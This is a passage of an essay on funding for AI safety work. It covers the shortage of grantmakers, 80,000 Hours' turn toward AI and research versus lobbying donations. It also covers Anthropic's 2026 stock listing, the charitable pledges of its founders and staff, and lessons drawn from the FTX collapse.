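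She also can't take all the credit, because she needs managers, lawyers and other colleagues. *AI safety funder bulletin* counts about 70 people working on AI safety at Coefficient Giving. If they give away $1 billion in 2026, they will average about $14 million each.

Even $3 million is 20 times what the trader donates. She can apply while still trading, so if her chances are poor, she loses little more than the time the application takes.

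The best evidence for a shortage of people comes from Coefficient Giving's technical safety team, which tripled its staff over about a year while its grants rose from $40 million to over $140 million. The team thought its grants did about as much good per dollar as before. If good projects had been running out, the added grants should have been worse. But the team was judging its own grants, and the supply of projects was growing because more researchers had become interested in safety. The team might have spent a good deal more in 2025 even without new staff.

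### Doubts about the shortage

The blogger Scott Alexander, who has sometimes chosen grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, was puzzled by Muehlhauser's post. He could immediately name five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund hires people for a month or two and moves millions of dollars to groups like these. He asked why Coefficient Giving couldn't do the same, if that works.

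Muehlhauser gave several reasons why a good group might still want money. It might be looking for other donors to avoid depending on Coefficient Giving. Its next project might be useful but below the bar for funding. It might have found new uses for money soon after its last grant, or be waiting for someone to review its renewal. Only the last two reasons suggest a shortage of grantmakers. A group looking for other donors lacks money, at least from sources other than Coefficient Giving.

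Marcus Abramovitch assumed that about 1,400 people worked on AI safety and 50 of them were full-time grantmakers, or 28 people for each grantmaker to fund. If a typical organisation employs ten people, that is about three organisations, and he thought a grantmaker should be able to handle more. A grantmaker from Coefficient Giving replied that 1,400 was probably too low, and that the comparison should also include people who could work on AI safety if somebody funded them. Abramovitch wasn't persuaded, because that could include nearly everyone. He thought a surplus of money might be a reason for some grantmakers to leave grantmaking and do safety work themselves.

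Aaron Scher asked what a field should do when it has plenty of money and few strong applicants. Hiring more people to read applications wouldn't help much. More grantmakers would help if they could get good new organisations started, but Scher hadn't seen enough evidence that they could.

Grantmakers can point to successes. In 2019, Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS, a research training programme. Its first cohort had five fellows, and it now takes around 100 at a time. MATS reports that more than 80 percent of its former participants work full-time on AI safety and security. But this is one of the best examples, chosen by people who like grantmaking, and Hazell says many of the most impressive successes are too sensitive to describe. A list of the founders whom grantmakers recruited, and what became of all their projects, would answer much of Scher's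 question, but nobody has published one.

Coefficient Giving had plenty of applicants. More than 1,500 people applied in the spring of 2026, according to a rejection email that one of them posted. Muehlhauser had extended the deadline because he thought too few people had applied. He explained that Coefficient Giving often hires fewer people than it planned to in a round, because too few meet its standard and managers don't have time to supervise weaker candidates. Several commenters asked why it didn't lower the standard or hire more managers, if the alternative was to leave millions of dollars unspent.

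The movement had the same shortage of judgement in 2018, but far more money is waiting now. The shortage is real, but funders partly choose it. They could take more risks with junior staff, investigate small grants less thoroughly, or pay experienced outsiders to review proposals. Hazell wrote in the comments that AI safety funders seem to investigate grants less rigorously than they did a year earlier.

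Nearly everyone who reports the staff shortage has a stake in it. Muehlhauser was advertising jobs on his team. Hazell had just left Coefficient Giving and was about to join another funder. 80,000 Hours discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder and used to employ the writer of its article. But these insiders also know the most about the shortage, because outsiders can't see which good proposals went unread. Their claim that there is a shortage is easier to believe than their estimates of what one more person is worth.

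### 80,000 Hours turns to AI

80,000 Hours decided in 2025 to put its new effort into helping people work on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly everything a person can. It had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, but it now thought that AGI was plausible by 2030 and that people had a short time to influence the technology before laws and habits became fixed. It kept its old articles on other problems online, but would do little or no new research on careers unrelated to AI.

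Some readers were upset. One wrote that the movement was losing a broad careers service that had built trust over thirteen years and that newer groups couldn't quickly replace. This reader would have preferred 80,000 Hours to keep its name for the old service and start a separate service for AI. 80,000 Hours answered that it might still create a second website, but had to decide what to do with its existing staff and audience. It said it didn't want to hide how urgent it thought AI risk was, and that not everyone who wants to do as much good as possible should work on AI.

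If AGI might arrive by 2030, careers that take many years to produce results lose some of their value, whether the person plans to work on AI safety or donate to it. This gives people more reason to use the skills they already have. A student who starts a doctorate in 2026 may finish too late to affect the first such systems, and a founder who hopes to sell her company in ten years may donate too late. A trader can donate this year, and a programmer can leave her job this year to join a safety group, if one will hire her.

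Since then, 80,000 Hours has given earning to give a modest place. Its *Earning to give* recommends that some readers consider it, mainly those who suit a well-paid job better than one that tackles a problem directly. In June 2026, 80,000 Hours listed eight careers under its AI heading, including technical research, security and advocacy, and put earning to give in a separate group with journalism and operations management. By August, it was telling people with the right skills that grantmaking might be the best thing they could do.

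### Research money and political money

The 2026 essay *Stop donating to AI safety research* accepts that grantmakers are struggling to spend the money they have. But it argues that political advocacy is badly short of money, and that donors should move their donations there.

The reason is partly legal. In the United States, people who give to an ordinary charity, known as a 501(c)(3), can deduct the gift from their taxable income, but the charity can do only limited lobbying and can't support candidates. A 501(c)(4) organisation can lobby without limit, but its donors get no deduction. Individuals are much freer than foundations to fund these organisations. Most private foundations can't give them much, and foundations that can may worry about their reputation.

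In technical research, the nonprofit FAR.AI raised over $30 million, and MATS received nearly $40 million from Coefficient Giving. The largest 501(c)(4) AI safety group spent $310,000 on federal lobbying in 2025, while the AI industry spent more than $100 million. The author argues that research achieves little if companies can ignore it, and that only legislation will make all of them use it.

A donor who gives to a lobbying group instead of a charity loses the tax deduction. Suppose she has an income of $5 million and gives $1 million to a charity. Under the rules that began in 2026, she can't deduct the first $25,000 of the gift, which is 0.5 percent of her income. Deducting the other $975,000 saves her 35 percent of that amount in federal tax, or $341,250, so the gift costs her $658,750. She could give $658,750 to a lobbying group for the same cost, so lobbying is the better choice if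 each dollar does at least 1.5 times as much good there. An engineer who earns $3 million and gives $15,000 gets no deduction either way, so the two gifts cost her the same.

The difference in spending doesn't show that a dollar of lobbying does 1.5 times as much good. Industry lobbyists work on many questions besides safety, and a small group might still lose with twice the money. A commenter on the essay added that lobbying is hard to see from outside, so donors can't easily tell who does it well. The commenter thought the real division was between research and advocacy, because charities that campaign for a halt to AI development were also short of money.

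The essay also overstates the imbalance. Its author searched Coefficient Giving's 158 grants from its AI fund in 2025 and found only three for policy work. Another commenter quickly named several more, and the author conceded that searching for the word "policy" was unreliable. But none of these seems to have gone to a 501(c)(4), so the narrower claim about lobbying still holds.

Perhaps the most useful evidence came from someone in Britain with five or six years of lobbying experience and good government contacts, who wanted to move into AI safety but had found only one or two suitable jobs in six to twelve months. One job-seeker doesn't prove much, but a field with qualified people and no salaries for them is short of money.

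Political money is growing too. According to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*, a group called Public First Action has passed at least $5.5 million to super PACs, committees that can spend without limit on elections. One of the groups recommended in *Stop donating to AI safety research* started with $20 million from Anthropic, and another accepts only gifts of $100,000 or more. In the forum discussion *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors?*, Zach Stein-Perlman, who advises donors on political giving, wrote in October 2025 that one of the groups he favoured already had money for most of 2026, though he still thought it could use more. Donors therefore can't assume that an advocacy group is short of money without checking its finances.

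Direct gifts to candidates suit smaller donors especially well because the law limits how much each person can give, so a billionaire can't replace a hundred people who each give the maximum. However, the gifts are public, and only citizens and permanent residents can make them. They can also hurt the candidate, as happened to one Bankman-Fried had supported.

Whether AI safety lacks money or people therefore depends on the kind of work. A well-known American research group can probably find the money for its next excellent researcher, so the mathematician would add more by taking that job than by funding it. A lobbying group, or a European think tank that wants European donors, may have a good candidate but no money to hire them. The mathematician can also do one kind of work and donate to another. If she takes the research job at $100,000, she can give $10,000 of it to a lobbying group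 that her employer's main funder can't support.

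## AI company employees as donors

A researcher who earns $100,000 a year can't give much of it away, but one who joined Anthropic in its early years could have worked on AI safety and still ended up with shares worth millions of dollars. Some people did roughly that, and many Anthropic employees have pledged part of their shares to charity.

Anthropic's founders were interested in giving before they started the company. As doctoral students, Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, once shared a car to a fellowship event and spent the ride discussing which causes could do the most good, according to an Associated Press report on KSL, a Utah news site. When they and five others founded Anthropic, all seven pledged to donate 80 percent of their shares. The company also runs a matching programme, in which it adds some of its own shares to those that employees pledge.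 About half the staff take part, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*.

Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* lists some of Anthropic's ties to effective altruism. Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark have signed the Giving What We Can pledge. Another co-founder, Ben Mann, wrote a 2019 post called "Why I now identify as an Effective Altruist". In early 2026 nearly 30 employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined. But Anthropic now employs 5,300 people, and its leaders avoid the effective altruist label. Many of the new donors may have no particular loyalty to the movement's charities.

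### The listing and the lock-up

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Anthropic (2026) reported that investors had bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each. A private sale to seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, brought the total raised to about $119.5 billion. At that share price, the company was worth about $1.5 trillion.

Nearly all of the $119.5 billion went to Anthropic, so hardly any of it can reach charities through employees. Existing shareholders sold only 23.6 million shares, for just under $2 billion. The listing mainly gave the staff a public price for their shares and a market where they can later sell them. KSL reports that many can't sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027. These restrictions, known as lock-ups, are common after a listing because heavy selling by insiders would push the price down.

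The restrictions have allowed some sales. In February 2026 Anthropic let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of shares, though buyers reportedly struggled to find willing sellers. According to MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Climb 4.1%*, chief financial officer Krishna Rao sold about $75 million of stock eight days after the listing, and a further release of shares is expected on 15 December.

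Founders of other companies often have a reason to put off large gifts, because they lose votes when they give away shares. Anthropic's founders have largely avoided this problem. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing a company makes before it sells shares to the public, describes a single share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder questions and no claim on profits. The founders own it together, so they can donate 80 percent of their ordinary shares and still control those votes.

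The company has also promised shares. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), published a month before the listing, announced an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund with 5 percent of the company. The fund might make large donations to nonprofits or directly pay groups of people, such as workers whose jobs AI has disrupted. It can't use its shares for lobbying or political giving.

The board may, but doesn't have to, add up to 2 percent more each time the share price rises 50 percent above the last milestone, starting from $83. The first milestone is therefore $124.50. The shares closed at $126.00 on 4 December, according to the German market report *Anthropic Aktie* (2026). But Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026), which compares the announcement with the S-1, explains that the closing price must beat the milestone on at least 90 of the last 120 trading days. The board therefore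 can't add shares under this rule before about April 2027.

### How much money there is

Anthropic puts the total at roughly 20 percent of its shares. This includes the founders' pledges, so anyone who adds their $112 billion on top counts it twice. Anthropic gives no full breakdown, but the published figures allow a rough one. The fund's 5 percent is 846,840,960 shares, so 20 percent is about 3.39 billion shares. Subtracting the fund and the founders' pledges leaves the employees' pledges and the company's match:

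| Part | Share of the company | Value at $83 | Value at $126 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledges | about 8% | $112 billion | $170 billion |
| Public Benefit Fund | 5% | $70 billion | $107 billion |
| Employees' pledges and company match | about 7% | $99 billion | $150 billion |
| Total | roughly 20% | $281 billion | $427 billion |

The third row is the least reliable because any error in the "roughly 20 percent" total carries over to it in full. If the true total is 19 percent, that row falls by $14 billion at the listing price.

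The last column should also worry charities, because the value of the pledges changes with the share price. The shares fell as low as $73.85 on 25 November and reached $128.27 on 4 December, raising the value of the founders' pledges from about $100 billion to $173 billion. That increase is about 70 times what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in all of 2026, but charities received no additional money from it.

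A founder who has made a pledge still owns her shares and may later change her mind, put off the gift for decades or find that the shares have lost most of their value. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

Anthropic has transferred the fund's shares, but only to a company it owns. The announcement made the transfer subject to stockholder approval. Eight days later, Anthropic reported in its S-1 that it had already contributed the shares, and Token Runner found no mention of a vote in the filing. For now, Anthropic's board decides where the fund's money goes. Sultan and Shah report in *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund* that Anthropic will publish more about the fund's governance in the coming months.

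Employees who want to give shares can use a donor-advised fund, an account that holds money for charity. The donor usually gets her tax deduction when she contributes and can choose the charities years later. She can't take the money back, but no charity can spend it until she has chosen where it goes.

Anthropic recorded $541 million of expenses for its gift-matching programme in 2025, more than Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety that year. But this figure covers gifts to every kind of cause and doesn't measure how much charities received or spent.

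AI safety will also have to compete with other causes for the money. KSL quotes Peter Singer, who sees a once-in-a-lifetime chance to reduce extreme poverty, and the head of a charity for wild animals, who expects quite a bit of new support. The US treasury secretary said that at least one Anthropic co-founder would soon donate to a government savings scheme for children. Still, 1 percent of the founders' pledges would be worth $1.12 billion at the listing price, so even a small share would transform AI safety funding if donors paid it out. Those donors would also face the shortage of grantmakers.

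The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI, like Anthropic, had pledged a large part of its shares to charity. A single institution, the OpenAI Foundation, already holds OpenAI's pledged shares. Its stake is about 26 percent of the company, worth roughly $220 billion at the March 2026 valuation, according to AI Coachella Valley (2026), a small news site. This is about twice the value of the founders' pledges at Anthropic's listing price, and the foundation doesn't have to wait for thousands of employees to decide. However, the $250 million it was earlier projected to give to AI safety in 2026 is only about 0.1 percent of its stake.

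### Safety work, earning to give or harm

Safety researchers have the strongest case for calling a job at Anthropic direct work. They can test whether the most capable models deceive users, which outsiders often can't do, and their results can affect what the company does next. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the start of training for its next major model by six weeks for safety reasons. A company needs safety staff to judge when such a delay is necessary and how to use the time.

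Holden Karnofsky, who led the latest revision of Anthropic's safety policy, has argued for methods that let companies reduce more and more risk without slowing down. If he is right, other companies may copy the methods because they would lose little by doing so, and one researcher's work can then make several companies safer.

This argument doesn't cover most of the 5,300 employees. An accountant or salesperson at Anthropic does direct work only if the company's existence makes the world safer. People who believe it does say that somebody will build powerful AI anyway, so it's better if some of the leading developers take the danger seriously.

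Earning to give requires only a large income and a donor who keeps her promise, so it doesn't depend on any such claim about the company. Suppose an engineer has $10 million in shares and gives away half, with a one-to-one match. Charities would receive $10 million. The trader from the earlier example, who donates $150,000 a year, would need 67 years to give that much.

Unlike the trader's replacement, the engineer's replacement might also have given generously, since about half the staff pledge shares. If there was an even chance that he would have made the same gift, then on average $5 million would have reached charity without her, and she can take credit for only the other $5 million. That is still far more than nearly anyone else who earns to give can donate.

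On the third view, her donations are irrelevant because she is helping to build technology that could kill everyone. Critics can cite Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. In his reading, the core of the business plan is to have AI systems build better AI systems, and the company claims it will otherwise lose to its rivals. He also concludes that Anthropic won't slow development unless the whole industry does, and that the filing plays down the danger. The six-week delay, announced a month later, suggests that Anthropic will accept some delay on its own, but such a short delay won't much reassure someone who thinks the technology should not exist yet.

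An example with invented numbers illustrates how much this disagreement matters. Suppose Anthropic's existence raises the chance of human extinction by one in a thousand. That is 8 million deaths in expectation among people now alive, or about 1,500 for each employee if they share responsibility equally. At GiveWell's estimate of $5,500 per life, saving 1,500 people would cost about $8.3 million. The engineer's $10 million would cover that, but her own additional $5 million wouldn't. To pass the 100-to-1 test that 80,000 Hours suggests for harmful jobs, she would have to direct about $830 million to bednets.

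If Anthropic lowers the chance of extinction by one in a thousand, and the credit is split equally among its employees, each saves 1,500 people in expectation before donating anything. Any donations from their shares add to that. An equal split is crude, since a researcher who makes models more capable has more influence than a receptionist. However the responsibility is divided, the main uncertainty is whether the company makes a catastrophe more or less likely. Nobody can measure that, and well-informed people disagree about it.

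Anthropic's defenders can argue that the company is replaceable, since OpenAI and Google would carry on if it shut down tomorrow and much of the risk would remain. This is a fair point about the total risk, but it doesn't show that Anthropic reduces it. A strong competitor also gives the others a reason to hurry. Anthropic says it must keep up with its rivals, and they could presumably say the same about Anthropic. Its work is also open to the objection that the people who would suffer most from a mistake haven't consented to the risk.

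A safety researcher can doubt her company and still reasonably think her own work does good. An engineer who makes the models more powerful will find her work much harder to justify if she believes faster progress is dangerous. She has to be confident that the company does more good than harm, and if she is wrong, even large donations probably won't make up for the damage.

### What these donors may not fund

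Critics expect the new donors to pay for technical safety research and to neglect groups that want to slow AI development or stop it. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, whom Transformer quotes, predicted that donors from the industry would be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". Transformer itself thinks that PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute are unlikely to get much. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused even Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group because it serves Anthropic's interests. (Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder, which Transformer discloses.)

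A donor could have this bias without being selfish. Suppose a founder intends to give away everything she owns, and a new law to slow AI development would cut Anthropic's share price by 10 percent. She would then have 10 percent less to give. For the seven founders together, that would be $11.2 billion less for charity at the listing price. Technical research that doesn't affect the company's plans would not reduce the amount she could give.

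Slowing down doesn't always hurt the share price. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day Amodei announced the six-week delay and proposed more government oversight. Other news helped, including the company's entry into the MSCI stock indexes, so the delay may have had little to do with the rise. Investors who accept a six-week delay might still sell if a government banned further training.

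The bias would matter most for groups that check the companies' safety claims. Anthropic's policy recommends that independent bodies with no financial interest in Anthropic review these claims. Karnofsky has pointed out that many employees have friends in AI safety and could become major donors to the kind of nonprofit that might do the reviewing. A reviewer could then own no Anthropic shares and still depend on donations from people who do. If it published a harsh report, it could lose some of those donors even if nobody threatened it.

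The usual reply is that these donors are numerous and make their own decisions. Half of 5,300 employees is about 2,650 people, and none of them alone can shut a group out of funding. If one in a hundred of them gave $100,000 a year to lobbying for slower AI development, they would raise nearly $2.7 million, more than eight times what the largest AI safety lobbying group spent on federal lobbying in 2025.

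This answer works for a small group that needs only a few sympathetic donors, but it is less convincing about the money as a whole. By the rough breakdown above, seven founders and one company board will decide where nearly two-thirds of the total goes, and the board's fund has ruled out lobbying and politics. The other donors may not be very independent of one another, since they share an employer and many will use the same few advisers, such as Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy. The critics are probably right that technical research will get most of the AI safety money, but groups opposed to the companies can still expect some of it.

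### Whether to give before the new money arrives

In 2013 Jeff Kaufman was a Google developer giving away nearly half his income. He now runs a biosecurity project and still normally donates half of what he earns. In December 2025 he considered giving more, drawing on his savings, because he expected Anthropic employees with similar views to have a lot of money soon.

Kaufman (2025), in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?*, imagines a charity that will receive $1 million from other people this year and $10 million next year. He has $200,000 to give it. If he gives it all this year, the charity gets $1.2 million this year and $10 million next year. If he gives half each year, it gets $1.1 million and then $10.1 million. The second $100,000 would add 9 percent to the charity's funding if he gave it this year, but only 1 percent if he gave it next year.

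How much the timing of a donation matters depends on how quickly extra money becomes less useful. If each doubling of a charity's budget does the same amount of good, the second $100,000 does nearly nine times as much good this year as next. If doubling only the budget raises output by 41 percent, the gentler assumption in the earlier model, it does about three times as much. If every dollar does the same good whatever the charity's budget, timing makes no difference.

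Kaufman admits that Anthropic could fail or take years to list, but his argument does not require the new donations to be likely. If the new donors never appear, the charity gets $1.2 million and then $1 million, which is only slightly worse than $1.1 million in both years. Under the assumption about doubling, giving everything now is the better choice if the $10 million has at least a 10 percent chance of arriving. Anthropic listed about seven months earlier than forecasters expected when he wrote, at five times the $300 billion valuation he mentioned.

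A donor who invests the $100,000 and gives it next year would need it to grow to about $900,000 to do as much good as giving it now. Even Anthropic's shares were up only 52 percent after their first two weeks.

His other caveat, that the employees may want to fund different things, is more important. If they avoid campaigns to halt AI development, those campaigns will have about as much money next year as this year, so their supporters have no reason to hurry to give. The argument for giving soon is strongest for charities the new donors will like.

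It also assumes that the charity can use the money now. A group that can't find anyone to hire will put the extra $100,000 in the bank and spend it next year, just as if he had waited. Kaufman knows from his own project that programmes take time to grow, so he especially favours gifts that prepare a charity to use more money later. GiveDirectly, for example, sends cash to poor households. Recipients need a mobile phone to receive payments, so the charity has raised money to build a supply chain for many more phones.

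Donors to AI safety may already have missed much of the opportunity to give early. Coefficient Giving is on course to nearly triple its commitments in 2026, and for a charity that already has $5 million this year, another $100,000 adds only 2 percent. It is probably too late to gain much by hurrying to fund a well-known research group, but donors still have until the spring to fund small groups that Coefficient Giving doesn't support and that Anthropic's employees might like.

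### How far the comparison with FTX holds

The FTX Future Fund also promised AI safety more money than the field had ever received. The most important difference is that Bankman-Fried spent his customers' deposits, while Anthropic makes its money by selling a product. Mowshowitz puts its revenue at $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic also had to publish its accounts before the listing, whereas FTX's customers had little more than Bankman-Fried's assurances to rely on.

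An honest company can still turn out to be worth much less than investors thought. MarketBeat cites roughly $900 billion in long-term commitments for computing and infrastructure, which Anthropic will have to pay for even if demand for AI disappoints.

Charities should have less to fear from clawbacks. Kaufman told Transformer that even if the whole AI industry collapsed, nobody would claw back donations of shares that employees had earned legitimately. That seems right for an employee who gives away her own property and can still pay her debts. The risk is less clear for grants from the Public Benefit Fund, because Anthropic owns the fund. If the company went bankrupt soon after a large grant, its creditors might try to recover the money, as FTX's did. Anthropic is very unlikely to go bankrupt soon, since by Mowshowitz's count it had $131 billion in hand even before the listing.

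The dependence on one company remains, because a crash in Anthropic's shares would reduce all its employees' giving at the same time. Even Coefficient Giving isn't fully separate from Anthropic, since Dustin Moskovitz was an early investor. He and Cari Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they wouldn't profit from it personally. If Coefficient Giving can draw on that stake, a research group funded by both Coefficient Giving and Anthropic's employees may have less diverse income than it thinks. A charity can protect itself by immediately selling any shares it receives, but it can't sell shares that somebody has only pledged.

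The new donors could also have more influence over AI safety than Bankman-Fried did. At the listing price, the co-founders' pledges average $16 billion each, about as much as FTX's founders had between them in 2021. Few AI safety groups had reason to investigate a cryptocurrency exchange, but many study, criticise or hope to regulate Anthropic. Those that take the new donors' money could become gentler with the company, which is a different risk from the one FTX's grantees ran by not asking where their money came from.

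In February 2026, Sam Anschell of Coefficient Giving urged organisations to expect more attention from journalists and to invest in "high-integrity conduct" before the money arrives. The head of Wild Animal Initiative told the Associated Press that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder.

People can still repeat one of the mistakes of 2022, planning around money that a donor didn't yet have. A group that hires ten researchers in January because it expects gifts in the spring is betting on a share price that has already moved by more than 70 percent in nine days. If it waits until it has received and sold the shares, at worst it will grow a few months later.

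The same goes for people who would join Anthropic now in order to donate. Investors valued the company at $380 billion in February 2026 and about $1.5 trillion in November. Ignoring newly issued shares, an employee who received $1 million of stock in February had nearly $4 million at the listing. Anthropic would have to be worth about $6 trillion for someone who receives $1 million of stock at the listing price to do as well.
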